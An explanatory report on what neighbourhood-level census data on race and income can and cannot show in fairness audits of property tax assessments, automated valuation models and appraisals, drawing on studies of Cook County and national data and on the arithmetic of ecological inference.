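# What block-group data on race and income can and cannot show in fairness audits of home valuation systems

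## Why housing audits rely on neighbourhood data

In the United States, local governments, mortgage lenders and property websites use estimates of what a home would sell for. Assessors make these estimates to set property tax and appraisers make them for lenders, but statistical models are increasingly used for both purposes. A fairness audit of a valuation system checks whether its errors harm some owners more than others, usually Black or low-income homeowners. Auditors can rarely look up an individual owner's race or income, so they use figures for the surrounding neighbourhood, most often the share of residents who are Black or the median household income, which limits what they can conclude.

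### The three kinds of valuation

Property tax assessment covers the most homes. A local assessor, often a county official, estimates each property's market value, and the local government taxes owners in proportion to that value, subject to any caps, credits or exemptions. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 survey by the assessors' professional association in which only 16 per cent of offices used an automated valuation model (AVM). An AVM is a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates market value from data on homes and sales. The other offices mostly used simpler methods, either applying tables that put a price on each extra bedroom or square foot or picking comparable homes by hand.

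An assessment error costs the owner money every year until someone corrects it. Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, replaced its older regressions and manual adjustments with a machine-learning model. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) estimates that in Chicago the change lowered the assessment of a $200,000 home by about 19 per cent relative to that of a home worth about $543,000. As an illustration, Liu converts this to roughly $660 a year at the city's tax rate. That figure assumes the whole relative change came from lowering the cheaper home's assessment rather than raising the more expensive one's.

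Besides assessors, property websites use AVMs to show visitors an estimated price, and lenders may use them when deciding on a mortgage. Zhu, Neal and Young (2024), in *Racial Disparities in Automated Valuation Models*, note that an estimate that is too low can limit what an owner gains from selling or refinancing, while one that is too high can lead a lender to underrate the risk of a loan and can help inflate prices that later fall. They also show why the average error is a poor summary. If a model undervalues one home by $20,000 and overvalues another by $20,000, its average error is zero even though both estimates are wrong. In Atlanta and Memphis they found no systematic undervaluation in majority-Black neighbourhoods, but the typical error there, as a percentage of the sale price, was about twice as large as in majority-white ones. Much of that difference came from lower prices, since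 the same dollar error is a larger percentage of a lower price.

Since October 1, 2025, a federal rule has required firms that use automated valuation models (AVMs) for mortgages on people's main homes to have policies and controls designed to ensure that the models comply with nondiscrimination law. The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) and five other agencies issued the rule, *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024), and left the choice of test to the firms.

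The third kind of valuation is a human appraisal. When a buyer and seller agree on a price, the buyer's lender usually hires an appraiser to independently estimate the home's value. Grodzicki, Cannon and colleagues (2024) explain in *Home Purchase Appraisals in Minority Neighborhoods* that the lender must base the loan on the lower of the appraised value and the agreed price, so an appraisal below the price matters much more than one above it.

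Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $300,000 for a home, planning to put down 20 per cent and borrow $240,000. If the home is appraised at $285,000, a lender that caps loans at 80 per cent of the appraised value will lend only $228,000. The buyer must then find another $12,000, accept a costlier loan with a smaller deposit, or withdraw. The seller may have to cut the price. A low appraisal can therefore hurt either the current owner or the future one, and the two may belong to different racial groups. This is one reason why it is less clear whose race counts as "the owner's race" in an appraisal audit than in a tax audit.

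### Assessment ratios and regressivity

Property tax audits are based on one number, the assessment ratio, which is a home's assessed value for tax divided by its sale price.

| | Sale price | Assessed value | Assessment ratio | Tax bill | Tax as a share of sale price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Home A | $150,000 | $165,000 | 1.10 | $3,300 | 2.2% |
| Home B | $600,000 | $540,000 | 0.90 | $10,800 | 1.8% |

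Home B's owner pays the larger bill, but home A's owner pays the higher rate. If the county assessed both homes at the same ratio to price and still raised $14,100 from the pair, the rate would be 1.88 per cent of market value and home A's bill would be $2,820, which is $480 less than it is now. Only differences in the ratio between homes matter here, so a county that assessed every home at half its price would still be taxing in proportion to value.

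Regressivity means the pattern in the table holds across a whole jurisdiction, with cheaper homes having higher assessment ratios than expensive ones. Smith and colleagues found it in 98 per cent of the US counties they studied between 2018 and 2023.

Corruption and legal caps on assessments explain some of the regressivity, but the usual cause is missing data. Buyers see a new kitchen or a damp basement that the assessor usually doesn't see. A model that lacks the details that make a home unusually cheap or expensive will estimate its value too close to the middle, so cheap homes are overvalued and expensive ones undervalued without anyone intending it. Because Black and low-income owners are more likely to own cheaper homes, regressivity by price is a reason to expect a disparity by race and income, but it doesn't measure that disparity.

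Using the ratio also means treating the sale price as the home's true value. If buyers pay less for a home because of who owns it or who lives nearby, a valuation that matches the sale price will include the same discount, and the audit will record no error. Zhu and colleagues distinguish what a property will sell for from what it is truly worth. Their audit, like nearly all audits of assessments and AVMs, addresses the sale price.

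### How an auditor attaches a neighbourhood to a home

In these audits, a neighbourhood is usually a census area. The Census Bureau divides every county into tracts, each tract into block groups, and each block group into blocks. In a city, a block is often a piece of land with a street on each side. A block group generally contains between 600 and 3,000 people, according to the bureau's *Geography Program Glossary*. The first digit of a block's number identifies its block group, so in tract 1210.02, blocks 3001 to 3999 all belong to block group 3.

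Auditors normally use block groups because they are the smallest areas for which the Census Bureau publishes both race and income. The full census counts everybody, so the Bureau can publish basic facts such as age, sex and race for single blocks. Income comes from the American Community Survey, which questions only a sample of households. Blocks have too few people for the Bureau to tabulate these answers while keeping respondents anonymous, as a geography guide from UCI Libraries explains. Many audits use the survey's five-year estimates, which pool answers over that period to get a usable sample.

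To attach block-group data on race and income to a home, the auditor converts the address to a latitude and longitude (geocoding), finds the block group that contains that point, and copies its published figures onto the home's record. Commercial property files often already list the block group, so the auditor only has to look up the figures in a table.

If the lookup returns 45 per cent Black residents and a median household income of $52,000, every home in the block group gets those two values. A Black surgeon and a white pensioner on the same street therefore have identical entries, which don't record either person's own race or income.

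A group's neighbourhood share is the fraction of an area's residents or homeowners who belong to that group, and the choice between residents and homeowners can matter a good deal. In an area where most tenants are Black and most owners are white, a high share of Black residents poorly describes the people who pay the property tax. Median income has the same problem, since it includes tenants' households. Smith and colleagues used the share of residents in each block group, Grodzicki and colleagues used the share of residents in each tract, and Zhu and colleagues used the share of homeowners in each tract. Tracts are larger than block groups, typically around 4,000 people, so each average covers more households.

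### Why the owner's own race and income are missing

Housing audits rely on neighbourhood data mostly because property records leave out the owner's race, which nobody needed to value the house. A county's property file describes a building and its transactions, including floor area, year built, and the date and price of the last sale. Assessors typically do not know the race of individual owners. Developers of automated valuation models (AVMs) train on much the same records, and some present the absence of race as a virtue. A statement quoted in GlobeSt's *Veros Claims No Evidence of Racial Bias in Its AVM* (2022) described AVMs as "blind to the demographic characteristics of the parties". But a model with no racial data can still make errors that differ by race, and its developer cannot check for them with those records alone. When Veros, an AVM developer, tested its own model for racial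 bias in 2022, it had full access to the model but lacked the race of individual owners, as outside auditors do. It instead looked for a correlation between the racial make-up of neighbourhoods and the number of homes that the model had misvalued by more than 15 per cent, and reported no evidence of bias.

Appraisers are in a similar position. The lender often gives them only the contract price and the buyer's name, and they might not meet the seller on the site visit.

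Other files do record race and income. The best known are HMDA data, the loan records that US lenders must report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, which include applicants' race and income. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) collects them and releases a public version with changes to protect privacy. CFPB's *2025 HMDA Data on Mortgage Lending Now Available* gives the number of reporting institutions as about 4,768. The public version omits the property's address and the date of the lender's decision, under a policy the Bureau set out in the Federal Register (2019), so an auditor can't simply look up the race of a home's owner. Even if every loan could be matched to a home, the data would miss people who bought with cash. Mortgages covered 65 per cent of owner-occupied homes in 2015, an old figure from the federal notice *Disclosure of Loan-Level HMDA Data* (2017).

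Measuring how property tax falls on individual incomes is even harder, because it requires joining data sets that separate agencies hold and deciding whether to count one year's income or a lifetime's. A retired owner with a paid-off house can look poor by annual income but comfortable by lifetime income.

FHFA holds a database of millions of individual appraisal reports and publishes aggregate statistics from it. Goldstein and Squires (2026) note in *Fair housing advocacy* that the annual figures stop at 2023. A housing law passed in July 2026 may eventually open more of the data. It orders the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to study whether a public appraisal database is feasible. The study must weigh borrowers' privacy, according to the Appraisal Institute's *Appraisal Provisions Included in the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act* (2026).

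Some researchers would use neighbourhood figures even if no data were missing. Grodzicki and colleagues argue that an appraiser who never meets the buyer or seller can hardly react to their race, but nearly always takes the neighbourhood into account. Liu similarly argues that in a segregated housing market, a valuation algorithm is more likely to spread inequity through patterns across places than by treating individual owners differently. Both arguments seem right, but they justify using the neighbourhood share only to measure how places fare, not how Black owners fare.

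### From areas to owners

Ecological inference means estimating how an outcome differs between groups of individuals using only area averages. For example, an auditor might use each block group's average assessment ratio and its share of Black owners to estimate the average ratio for Black owners. These averages rarely determine the answer, so the estimate also depends on assumptions about how ratios vary among owners within each block group.

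Aggregation bias is the gap between an association measured across areas and the association among the individuals who live in them. It can make a disparity look larger or smaller than it is, or reversed. Auditors can't determine the size of the bias from area averages alone.

A neighbourhood effect and an owner gap can produce the same pattern across areas. A neighbourhood effect is the difference in outcome that comes with living in an area of a given composition, whatever the owner's own group. A model that overvalues every house in a mostly Black block group, including white-owned houses, has a neighbourhood effect. An owner gap is the average difference in outcome between owners of different groups within the same area. It could arise if white owners who appealed their assessments won reductions more often than their Black neighbours. To observe an owner gap directly, an auditor needs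 to know who owns which house, or at least to have an imputed race for each owner, which is a probability of belonging to each racial group calculated from a name, an address or both.

Reformers and assessors face this problem when they report improvements. Smith and colleagues, for example, found that adding census data to assessment models would lower assessed values, on average, in block groups where more than about 30 per cent of residents are Black. A county could adopt such a model and see that result without knowing whether the homes whose values fell belonged mainly to Black owners or to other owners in the same block groups. Likewise, a change in values in low-income block groups does not by itself show how low-income owners fared.

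## Deciding whether the claim is about places, groups or one homeowner

An auditor who reports a racial disparity in home valuations may mean that the system values homes in mostly Black areas differently from homes elsewhere, that it values Black owners' homes differently on average, or that it valued one particular owner's home differently. These claims need different data, and proving one does not prove the others. The national study by Smith and colleagues and Liu's study of Cook County both rely mainly on block-group data, so most of what they establish is about places.

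### The data each claim needs

| Claim | What the auditor compares | Data needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Places: assessment ratios are higher in mostly Black areas | Average ratios in areas with different shares of Black residents or homeowners | Valuations, sale prices, locations and published neighbourhood shares |
| Groups: Black owners have higher ratios on average | Average ratios of Black owners and of other owners | Valuations and sale prices, plus each owner's race or imputed race |
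| One homeowner: the system treated this owner differently | This home's valuation and the one it would have had under a different owner | The home's own file, with its recorded features, comparable sales, staff changes and appeals |

A claim about places is the easiest to support, because every input is either public or for sale. The Cook County Assessor's Office made such a claim in *Assessor Kaegi, South and West Side Community Leaders Urge Legislature to Pass* (2025), saying that jumps in tax bills had hit Chicago's Black and Latino neighbourhoods hardest. That can be true regardless of who owns the homes. In *Brace For Impact*, Quig and Nitkin (2025) reported that assessments had doubled for 37,000 homes in historically neglected parts of the city, and that experts and county officials attributed the rise partly to investors. A block-group average counts an investor's rental house the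 same as a longtime resident's own home.

A claim about groups needs data on each owner's race or income, and a decision about whether to compare owners across the whole county or only within the same area. If Black owners have higher assessment ratios only because they live where everyone's ratio is high, they still pay more property tax on average relative to their homes' value, but no more than other owners in the same area. An auditor should say which comparison the claim uses, since a county would fix a gap between areas differently from a gap between owners within an area.

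People retelling a claim about places or prices can easily turn it into a claim about groups. In September 2025 the Cook County Assessor's Office announced in *Cook County Homeowners Saved $1.9 Billion Under Fritz Kaegi's Reforms* that its reforms had saved "middle and lower-income homeowners" that sum. It was reporting an evaluation by Christopher Berry, a University of Chicago professor and a co-author of the national study. Smith and colleagues, citing the same evaluation, describe savings of over a billion dollars for owners of homes in the bottom 70 per cent of the price distribution, which is a claim about cheaper homes. Owners of cheaper homes probably have lower incomes on average, but sale prices don't show how much of the money went to lower-income owners.

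A claim about one homeowner needs evidence about that person's home. *Riverdale homeowner's nearly $17K tax bill raises questions about Cook County assessments* (Ewing, 2026) described a bill that critics of the county's system considered an extreme outlier that might warrant correction. A large bill can come from a high assessment or a high tax rate, and ABC7 Chicago's *'Highballed'* attributed the high rates in Chicago's south and southwest suburbs mostly to the cost of schools. Separating the two requires looking at how the county valued the house. The county now publishes part of that record. *Does Location Really Matter* (Cook County Assessor's Office, 2025) describes an online tool that shows owners the five sales that most influenced their home's value, along with the physical and location features the model used.

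Even a clear error in that file would not show that the owner's race caused it, and neither would a neighbourhood average. If a county over-assesses homes in Black areas by 10 per cent on average, some homes there are still under-assessed, and the average doesn't show which.

### Adding census data to assessment models

Smith and colleagues wanted to know whether assessors could make property tax more accurate and less regressive with data that anyone can download. They bought records of 26 million single-family home sales from Cotality, a property data company, covering 2,844 of the 3,007 US counties from 2018 to 2023. They kept only arm's-length sales, those between parties with no prior connection, and left out foreclosures. They matched each home with survey figures for its block group, including education, marital status, median age and income, unemployment and the share of households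 on food assistance, but did not use race or ethnicity.

For each county, the researchers then trained two random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts homes by a series of yes-or-no questions. One forest predicted the sale price from the county's existing assessed value and the date of sale. The other used the same inputs plus the block-group figures, so any difference between the two came from the census data. The researchers trained both forests on earlier sales and tested them on the most recent year. They excluded counties with fewer than 100 sales, as well as the 17 states that cap increases in assessments, because a cap can make an assessment wrong for legal reasons. That left 1,619 counties.

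They measured accuracy as the average error, as a percentage of the sale price. Their main measure of regressivity in this test was the price-related differential, which is the average assessment ratio divided by the ratio of total assessed value to total sale price. The average ratio weights every home equally, while the ratio of totals gives expensive homes more weight, so the differential is above 1 when cheaper homes have higher ratios. For example, a $150,000 home assessed at $165,000 has a ratio of 1.10, and a $600,000 home assessed at $540,000 has a ratio of 0.90. Their average ratio is 1.00 and their ratio of totals is $705,000 to $750,000, or 0.94, which gives a differential of about 1.06. Assessors' professional standards treat anything above 1.03 as regressive.

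Census data significantly changed both accuracy and regressivity in 238 of the 1,619 counties. Both improved in 229 of those. In the other nine, which included Washington, DC, and Queens in New York City, one improved and the other worsened. In Franklin County, Ohio, which contains most of Columbus, the average error fell by 4.4 percentage points and the differential by 0.016. In Queens, the error fell by 0.9 points but the differential rose by 0.003. In the remaining 1,381 counties, at least one measure did not change significantly, so the study doesn't show that census data helps everywhere.

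The same models lowered assessments on average in block groups above about 30 per cent Black and raised them on average in those below that share. When Smith and colleagues sorted block groups by median household income instead, assessments fell in poorer block groups and rose in richer ones, roughly in proportion to income. Errors shrank at all levels of Black population share and income. In percentage terms, they shrank slightly more in predominantly Black block groups than elsewhere, and most in low-income ones.

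Smith and colleagues warn that these block-group averages might reflect changes for non-Black or wealthy residents of predominantly Black or poor neighbourhoods. They call the findings "not conclusive regarding individual-level outcomes" and offer them as a basis for later work. Readers could easily take the heading above the results, "Census Data Also Improves Outcomes By Race and Income", as a stronger claim.

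The 30 per cent threshold shows why the warning matters. If assessments fall in a block group where 31 per cent of residents are Black, most of the residents who benefit may well be non-Black. A Black owner in a block group where 10 per cent of residents are Black would probably see an increase. To find the average change for Black owners, an auditor would have to know how many of them own homes in each kind of area and which homes are theirs.

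The design of the model limits the claim further. The model can distinguish two homes in the same block group only by their existing assessments and sale dates, because its other inputs are the same for both. If a Black owner and a white owner on the same street have equal assessments and sell in the same month, the model gives both homes the same new value, even if the Black owner's house has an old roof and is worth $20,000 less. Both assessments may fall because of the neighbourhood, but the two homes' assessment ratios will still differ. Census data can correct errors that homes in an area share, but it can do little about a gap between Black and white owners within that area.

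Both this study and Liu's are also limited to homes that sold, because an assessment ratio requires a sale price. Smith and colleagues found no significant differences between sold homes and all assessed homes in size, age, number of bedrooms and similar features. That is reassuring about the houses, but it doesn't show that sellers resemble owners who haven't sold.

### A before-and-after test in Cook County

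Smith and colleagues simulated a reform, while Liu studied one that Cook County had carried out. The county's older system used a separate regression for each township, as its assessment districts are called, and staff did not document their manual adjustments. The new system uses gradient-boosted trees, which are decision trees built in sequence so that each corrects the errors of those before it. It also uses much richer location data. The county introduced it in Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022, and the southern and western suburbs in 2023.

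This timetable allowed a difference-in-differences comparison, which takes the change in an outcome where a reform took effect and subtracts the change over the same period where it had not. Liu's main sample has 176,567 sales of single-family homes from 2018 to 2022. The outcome was how steeply the assessment ratio rises or falls with the block group's minority share, among homes of the same price in the same township. "Minority" here means Black and Hispanic residents combined, so this slope doesn't describe Black areas specifically, let alone Black homeowners.

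In Chicago in 2020, Liu's slope for the logarithm of the ratio against minority share was −0.415. Among homes that sold at the same price, the ratio was therefore about 34 per cent lower in a block group with only minority residents than in one with none, and about 4 per cent lower for a ten-point increase in minority share. The reform changed the slope by an estimated +0.130. Adding that to the 2020 figure gives about −0.285, or a ratio about 25 per cent lower across the full range of shares.

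Liu tests how certain the change is in two ways, which differ in what counts as an independent piece of evidence. The first counts each of the county's 38 townships separately and gives a standard error of 0.067 for the original slope and 0.038 for the change. On that basis the change is very unlikely to be due to chance, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.05 to 0.21. But the county introduced the model by region, and only one of its three large regions had it in 2021. Liu therefore prefers a method that works with the three regions. This method, a wild bootstrap, randomly flips and rescales the regression's errors, region by region, to see how often chance alone produces a result as large as the real one. It gives p-values of 0.117 for the original slope and 0.122 for the change, both above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

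Liu acknowledges that the bootstrap is rough with only three regions. The smaller standard errors are good evidence that the slope moved in Chicago relative to the suburbs, but much weaker evidence that the new model moved it, because anything else that happened across Chicago at the same time could have produced the same pattern. Another reason for doubt is that the slope also rose by about 0.12 when the county revalued the southern suburbs in 2020, before the new model existed. Liu therefore treats the fall in regressivity by price as the study's strongest result and the racial result as less decisive.

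### Why the slope changes sign

A negative slope means that among homes of equal price, those in areas with more minority residents had lower ratios, and so lower effective tax rates. But when Liu averaged the ratios of all homes sold in Chicago in 2018 and 2019, without adjusting for price, the averages were substantially higher in areas with more minority residents. Both patterns are real, and one crude valuation model can produce both.

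Suppose the average home in a township sells for $300,000, with an average of $200,000 in a mostly minority neighbourhood and $400,000 in a mostly white one. The assessor's data on each house capture only half of what determines its price, and the model fills in the rest with averages. Each assessed value is the sum of 50 per cent of the home's true price, 20 per cent of the neighbourhood average and 30 per cent of the township average.

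| Home | Sale price | Assessed value | Assessment ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average home, mostly minority neighbourhood | $200,000 | $230,000 | 1.15 |
| Average home, mostly white neighbourhood | $400,000 | $370,000 | 0.93 |
| Expensive for its area, mostly minority neighbourhood | $300,000 | $280,000 | 0.93 |
| Cheap for its area, mostly white neighbourhood | $300,000 | $320,000 | 1.07 |

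The average home in the minority neighbourhood is over-assessed through ordinary regressivity, because it is cheap for the township and the township average pulls its value up. The two $300,000 homes differ only in their neighbourhood average, which pulls the value of the one in the minority neighbourhood down towards $200,000 and the other up towards $400,000, so here the home in the minority neighbourhood has the lower ratio. Liu calls this use of shared averages "pooling" and argues that the county's old system did it in both ways.

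This makes it hard to call the reform's racial result good or bad for minority areas. Moving a negative slope towards zero means raising assessments in those areas relative to homes of the same price elsewhere, but the simple averages moved the other way over the same period. The gap between areas narrowed sharply in 2020, probably because the county's pandemic cuts to assessments favoured minority neighbourhoods. From 2021, the areas with the most minority residents generally had lower ratios than those with the fewest. Liu cautions against reading the change in slope as the system becoming "pro-white", and the slope and averages together support that caution.

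So even a claim about places is incomplete until the auditor says which homes are being compared. The simple averages show whether minority areas bear more than their share of the tax, while the slope shows whether the system gives equal values to homes that sell for the same price. An auditor who published only one of the two could make Chicago's old system look biased against minority neighbourhoods or in favour of them, depending on which one.

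### Using surnames instead of neighbourhoods

Liu checked whether the result depends on using block groups. One check used the minority share of the census block, a much smaller area. Another dropped neighbourhoods and used the seller's surname to estimate the probability that the seller was Black or Hispanic.

| Measure of minority status | Sales | Slope in 2020 | Change after the reform | Standard error of the change | Bootstrap p-value of the change |
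| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share in the block group | 176,567 | −0.415 | +0.130 | 0.038 | 0.122 |
| Share in the block | 176,567 | −0.394 | +0.128 | 0.046 | 0.131 |
| Seller's surname | 101,256 | −0.105 | +0.087 | 0.052 | 0.158 |

The block-level figures are almost the same as the block-group ones, so the result doesn't depend on where the Census Bureau draws its smallest boundaries. They still describe places, though, and a block can contain owners of different races.

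The surname figures come closer to a claim about groups. Liu fairly describes the changes of 0.13 and 0.09 as having the same sign and a similar size, but the slopes started at very different levels. In 2020 the surname slope was only a quarter as steep as the block-group slope, so a change of 0.087 would remove more than four-fifths of it, while a change of 0.130 removes less than a third of the block-group slope. Some of the difference in steepness may come from the sample, since the surname check has about 75,000 fewer sales. Some surely comes from misclassification, because surnames are an imprecise guide to race and errors in a measure usually flatten its slope.

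The correlation between the surname estimate and the block group's minority share was 0.34, so either measure accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation in the other. The two are far from interchangeable. Minority share may still be more closely related to an owner's actual race than to the surname estimate, because the surname estimate has errors of its own.

The surname check does not isolate an owner gap either. Liu used the surname estimate in place of the neighbourhood share rather than alongside it. Sellers with surnames common among Black or Hispanic people are more likely to live in minority areas, so the system's treatment of those areas affects their homes too. A rough calculation, which assumes the two measures are about equally spread out and ignores the controls for price and township, shows how much this could matter. A block-group slope of −0.415 and a correlation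 of 0.34 would produce a surname slope of about −0.14 even if the system treated all neighbours alike. The observed slope of −0.105 is not far from that. The same arithmetic predicts a change of about 0.04, which is within one standard error of the 0.087 that Liu found. The surname results are therefore compatible with either no owner gap or a modest one. Comparing owners within the same block group would test for an owner gap more directly.

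### The case for measuring harm to neighbourhoods

Liu thinks the surname check and the neighbourhood measure answer different questions, and that the neighbourhood measure answers the right one for an automated system in a segregated city.

The model's inputs describe the building and its location, including flood risk, airport noise and distance to public transport, but contain no information about the owner. It will therefore give two identical houses on the same street much the same value, whoever owns them. Under the old system, an employee adjusting values by hand could in principle have treated individual owners differently. The new system offers much less opportunity for that, so Liu expects any racial pattern to arise through location instead.

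Liu borrows the legal terms disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their race, and disparate impact, which means that a neutral rule falls more heavily on one racial group. The study concerns disparate impact, applied to neighbourhoods instead of people. The standing of disparate impact in US housing law is in dispute. The Department of Housing and Urban Development added it to its regulations in 2013 and proposed removing those regulations in January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). Liu's argument doesn't depend on the outcome, since a tax can be unfair to a neighbourhood without being illegal.

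Evidence about how the old system went wrong also supports a focus on places. Liu compared how well two kinds of location data explained Chicago's assessed values after accounting for house features. In 2018, broad neighbourhood averages explained 19 per cent of the remaining variation and finer geography, such as school zones and flood exposure, explained 18 per cent. By 2021 the figures were 12 and 24 per cent, and the average error had fallen from 40 to 28 per cent of the sale price. When Liu compared only homes within the same assessor's neighbourhood, the minority slope shrank from −0.415 to −0.077. This is a weak test because block-group shares vary little inside such a neighbourhood, but it fits the view that most of the racial pattern lies between neighbourhoods.

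Liu's argument can be taken a step further. Suppose a model over-assesses every home in a mostly Black neighbourhood by 15 per cent. Comparing Black and white owners within the neighbourhood would show no gap. Comparing them across the whole county would understate the harm, because the white group would include over-assessed owners from that neighbourhood. A comparison between neighbourhoods would show the full 15 per cent. Cook County keeps assessed values in force for three years, so anyone who buys a home in the neighbourhood during that period takes on the same error. In such a case the harm depends on where the home is, and an auditor who knows that learns little more about who bears it from the owner's race.

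Measuring by neighbourhood also suits the remedies assessors have, because they can add better location data without knowing anything about the owners. Using an owner's race in the model would be far harder, even if assessors knew it. Smith and colleagues point out that a US government body that wants to take race into account must show a "strong basis in evidence" that a disparity exists, that the body is responsible for it and that corrective action is justified. Recent court decisions have moved towards barring race from such models for any purpose.

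### Which claims that defence covers

There is a good case for auditing neighbourhoods, which doesn't require knowing any owner's race. Such an audit can support the claims that Chicago's old system gave homes of equal price lower ratios in block groups with more minority residents, and that this pattern weakened after 2021, although the cause of the change is in doubt. It would also justify a county in fixing an error that affects a whole neighbourhood without first finding out who lives there.

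The evidence does not show that the reform reduced inequality between Black and white owners. Liu mostly stays within what the evidence supports, but in describing the paper's contribution credits the new system with reducing "race-based" inequality in the tax burden as well as inequality by price. The evidence on price is solid. On race, "race-based" can only mean based on the share of Black and Hispanic residents nearby, many of whom may be tenants, and the p-value for that result is 0.12 by Liu's preferred method.

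A model's lack of data about owners nearly rules out disparate treatment by the model, but a gap between Black and white owners can still arise. Assessors rarely see inside a home, so if Black owners in a block group have had less money for repairs than their white neighbours, their homes will sell for less than the model predicts and will have higher ratios of assessed value to sale price. The same will happen if buyers offer Black sellers less for identical homes. In both cases the model applies the same rules to both groups' homes, but the Black owners pay a higher effective tax rate.

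People also make decisions after the model has run. County staff review some values by hand before they become final, and owners can appeal, first to the assessor and then to a separate Board of Review. Much may therefore depend on the owner. In Liu's data, about 13 per cent of homes had an appeal in a given year. Among homes with similar assessed values in the same township, the rate was 5.4 percentage points lower in an all-minority block group than in one with no minority residents. Owners in minority areas who did appeal were less likely to hire a professional, although they won somewhat larger reductions.

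Liu shows that appeals did not undo the reform's effect on neighbourhoods, since the change in the minority slope was 0.130 before appeals and 0.139 after both stages. But that result again uses the block group's minority share. If white owners in a mostly Black block group appeal more often than their Black neighbours and win, the block group's average ratio falls and the neighbourhood looks better treated, while the gap between Black and white neighbours grows. This could realistically happen, since Liu cites other research in which lower-income and Hispanic owners used appeals least. Neighbourhoods may be the right place to look for an automated valuation model's own errors, but the value on the tax bill may also reflect whether the owner appealed.

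## Why one block-group pattern fits different outcomes for homeowners

Suppose a block group has 100 homes, 40 of them with Black owners, and a new valuation model lowers assessments there by 4 per cent on average. Its Black share is above the roughly 30 per cent at which Smith and colleagues found that census data began to lower assessments, so an auditor might report that the new model helps Black homeowners. The auditor may be right, but the same average would appear if the model had left Black owners' assessments unchanged, or raised them, while lowering other owners' assessments by more than 4 per cent on average.

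### Three outcomes behind one average

| Average change for the 40 Black owners | Average change for the 60 other owners | Average change for all 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −10% | 0% | −4% |
| 0% | −6.7% | −4% |
| +2% | −8% | −4% |

All three outcomes are possible. Black owners might hold most of the small, older houses that the county used to overvalue, or other owners might hold most of them. In the third case, the model might raise every assessment by 2 per cent, and the other owners might then appeal and win reductions averaging 10 points while their Black neighbours don't appeal.

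An accounting identity ties the numbers in each row together:

area average = (Black share of owners × Black owners' average) + (other owners' share × other owners' average)

In the first row, the area average is 0.4 × −10 plus 0.6 × 0, or −4. This identity requires no statistical assumption because it only adds up the homes in two groups. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) treats it as the starting point for the subject. The auditor knows the area average and the Black share, which leaves one equation with two unknowns. If the area average stays at −4, each point added to the Black owners' average takes two-thirds of a point off the other owners' average.

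Cho and Manski (2008), in *Cross-Level/Ecological Inference*, give the example of a precinct where 150 Black and 350 white voters cast 300 Democratic votes between them. An analyst can't tell from these totals how many of those votes came from each group. If the analyst also learns that 100 of the Black voters chose the Democrat, subtraction shows that 200 of the white voters did too.

The identity must also use the Black share of owners, not of residents. If 40 per cent of residents are Black but only 20 of the 100 owners are, cutting only Black owners' valuations by 10 per cent would lower the average by 2 per cent, not 4.

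### From one block group to a whole county

Comparing block groups might seem to supply the missing information. If assessments fall further wherever more of the owners are Black, Black owners look like the people getting the cuts. To see whether that follows, write the outcome for each home as a sum:

outcome = a + b × (1 if the owner is Black, 0 if not) + c × (Black share of owners in the area) + error

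Here a is the average outcome in an area with no Black owners, and b is the owner gap. The neighbourhood effect, c, is the difference in outcome between living where all the owners are Black and living where none are.

Now average this over all the homes in an area. The ones and zeros average to the area's Black share, and the errors roughly cancel, which gives:

area average = a + (b + c) × (Black share of owners in the area)

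A line fitted across areas therefore has a slope of b + c, the sum of the owner gap and the neighbourhood effect. An auditor who finds a slope of −10 knows that the two add up to −10 but not how much each contributes, so the slope alone can't be used to measure either one.

Many audits are really after a third quantity, the overall gap between the county's Black owners and all its other owners. It contains the whole owner gap. It also contains part of the neighbourhood effect, because Black owners more often live in areas where many owners are Black. The formula is:

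overall gap = b + c × S, where S = (variance of the area shares) ÷ p(1 − p)

and p is the Black share of all owners in the county. The variance counts every home equally, so areas with more homes weigh more.

S measures segregation as the difference between the average Black share of owners in the areas where Black owners live and in the areas where other owners live. Let X be the Black share of owners in an area and p the mean of X. Areas contribute Black owners in proportion to X, so the average share around a Black owner is the mean of X² divided by p, which equals p + Var(X)/p. The average share around any other owner is p − Var(X)/(1 − p). The difference, S, is therefore Var(X)/[p(1 − p)]. S is 0 if every area has the same Black share, and 1 if every area has either only Black owners or none.

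Suppose a county has four areas of 100 homes each, with Black shares of 0, 50, 50 and 100 per cent. Here p is 0.5, the variance of the shares is 0.125, and S is 0.125 ÷ 0.25 = 0.5. The average change in assessments is 0 in the first area, −5 per cent in the two mixed areas and −10 per cent in the last, so the slope is −10. Each row below produces exactly those four averages, and its figures are all percentage changes or differences between them.

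| Owner gap (b) | Neighbourhood effect (c) | Black owners in mixed areas | Other owners in mixed areas | All Black owners | All other owners | Overall gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −10 | 0 | −10 | 0 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| 0 | −10 | −5 | −5 | −7.5 | −2.5 | −5 |
| +5 | −15 | −2.5 | −7.5 | −6.25 | −3.75 | −2.5 |
| +15 | −25 | +2.5 | −12.5 | −3.75 | −6.25 | +2.5 |

An auditor who reads the slope as a difference between owners would conclude in all four rows that Black owners got cuts 10 points larger than other owners got. That is right in the first row and twice the true figure in the second. In the last row, other owners got larger cuts on average, so the sign is wrong. That row requires two large effects in opposite directions, so it is probably the least likely of the four, but none of its figures is extreme. In the mixed areas, Black owners' assessments rise by 2.5 per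 cent and their neighbours' fall by 12.5 per cent.

### How segregation changes the error

The aggregation bias is the area slope minus the overall gap, or (b + c) − (b + cS) = c × (1 − S). In the table, it ranges from 0 in the first row to −12.5 in the last. The bias can also make a gap look smaller than it is. If the owner gap is −15 and the neighbourhood effect is +5, the slope is still −10 but the overall gap is −12.5.

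*Monotone Ecological Inference* (Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this that doesn't depend on the straight-line model. The bias comes from how outcomes within each group vary with an area's composition. If Black owners fare the same wherever they live, and so do other owners, there is no bias. The bias can also be zero by chance, when the two groups' outcomes vary with composition in ways that cancel out.

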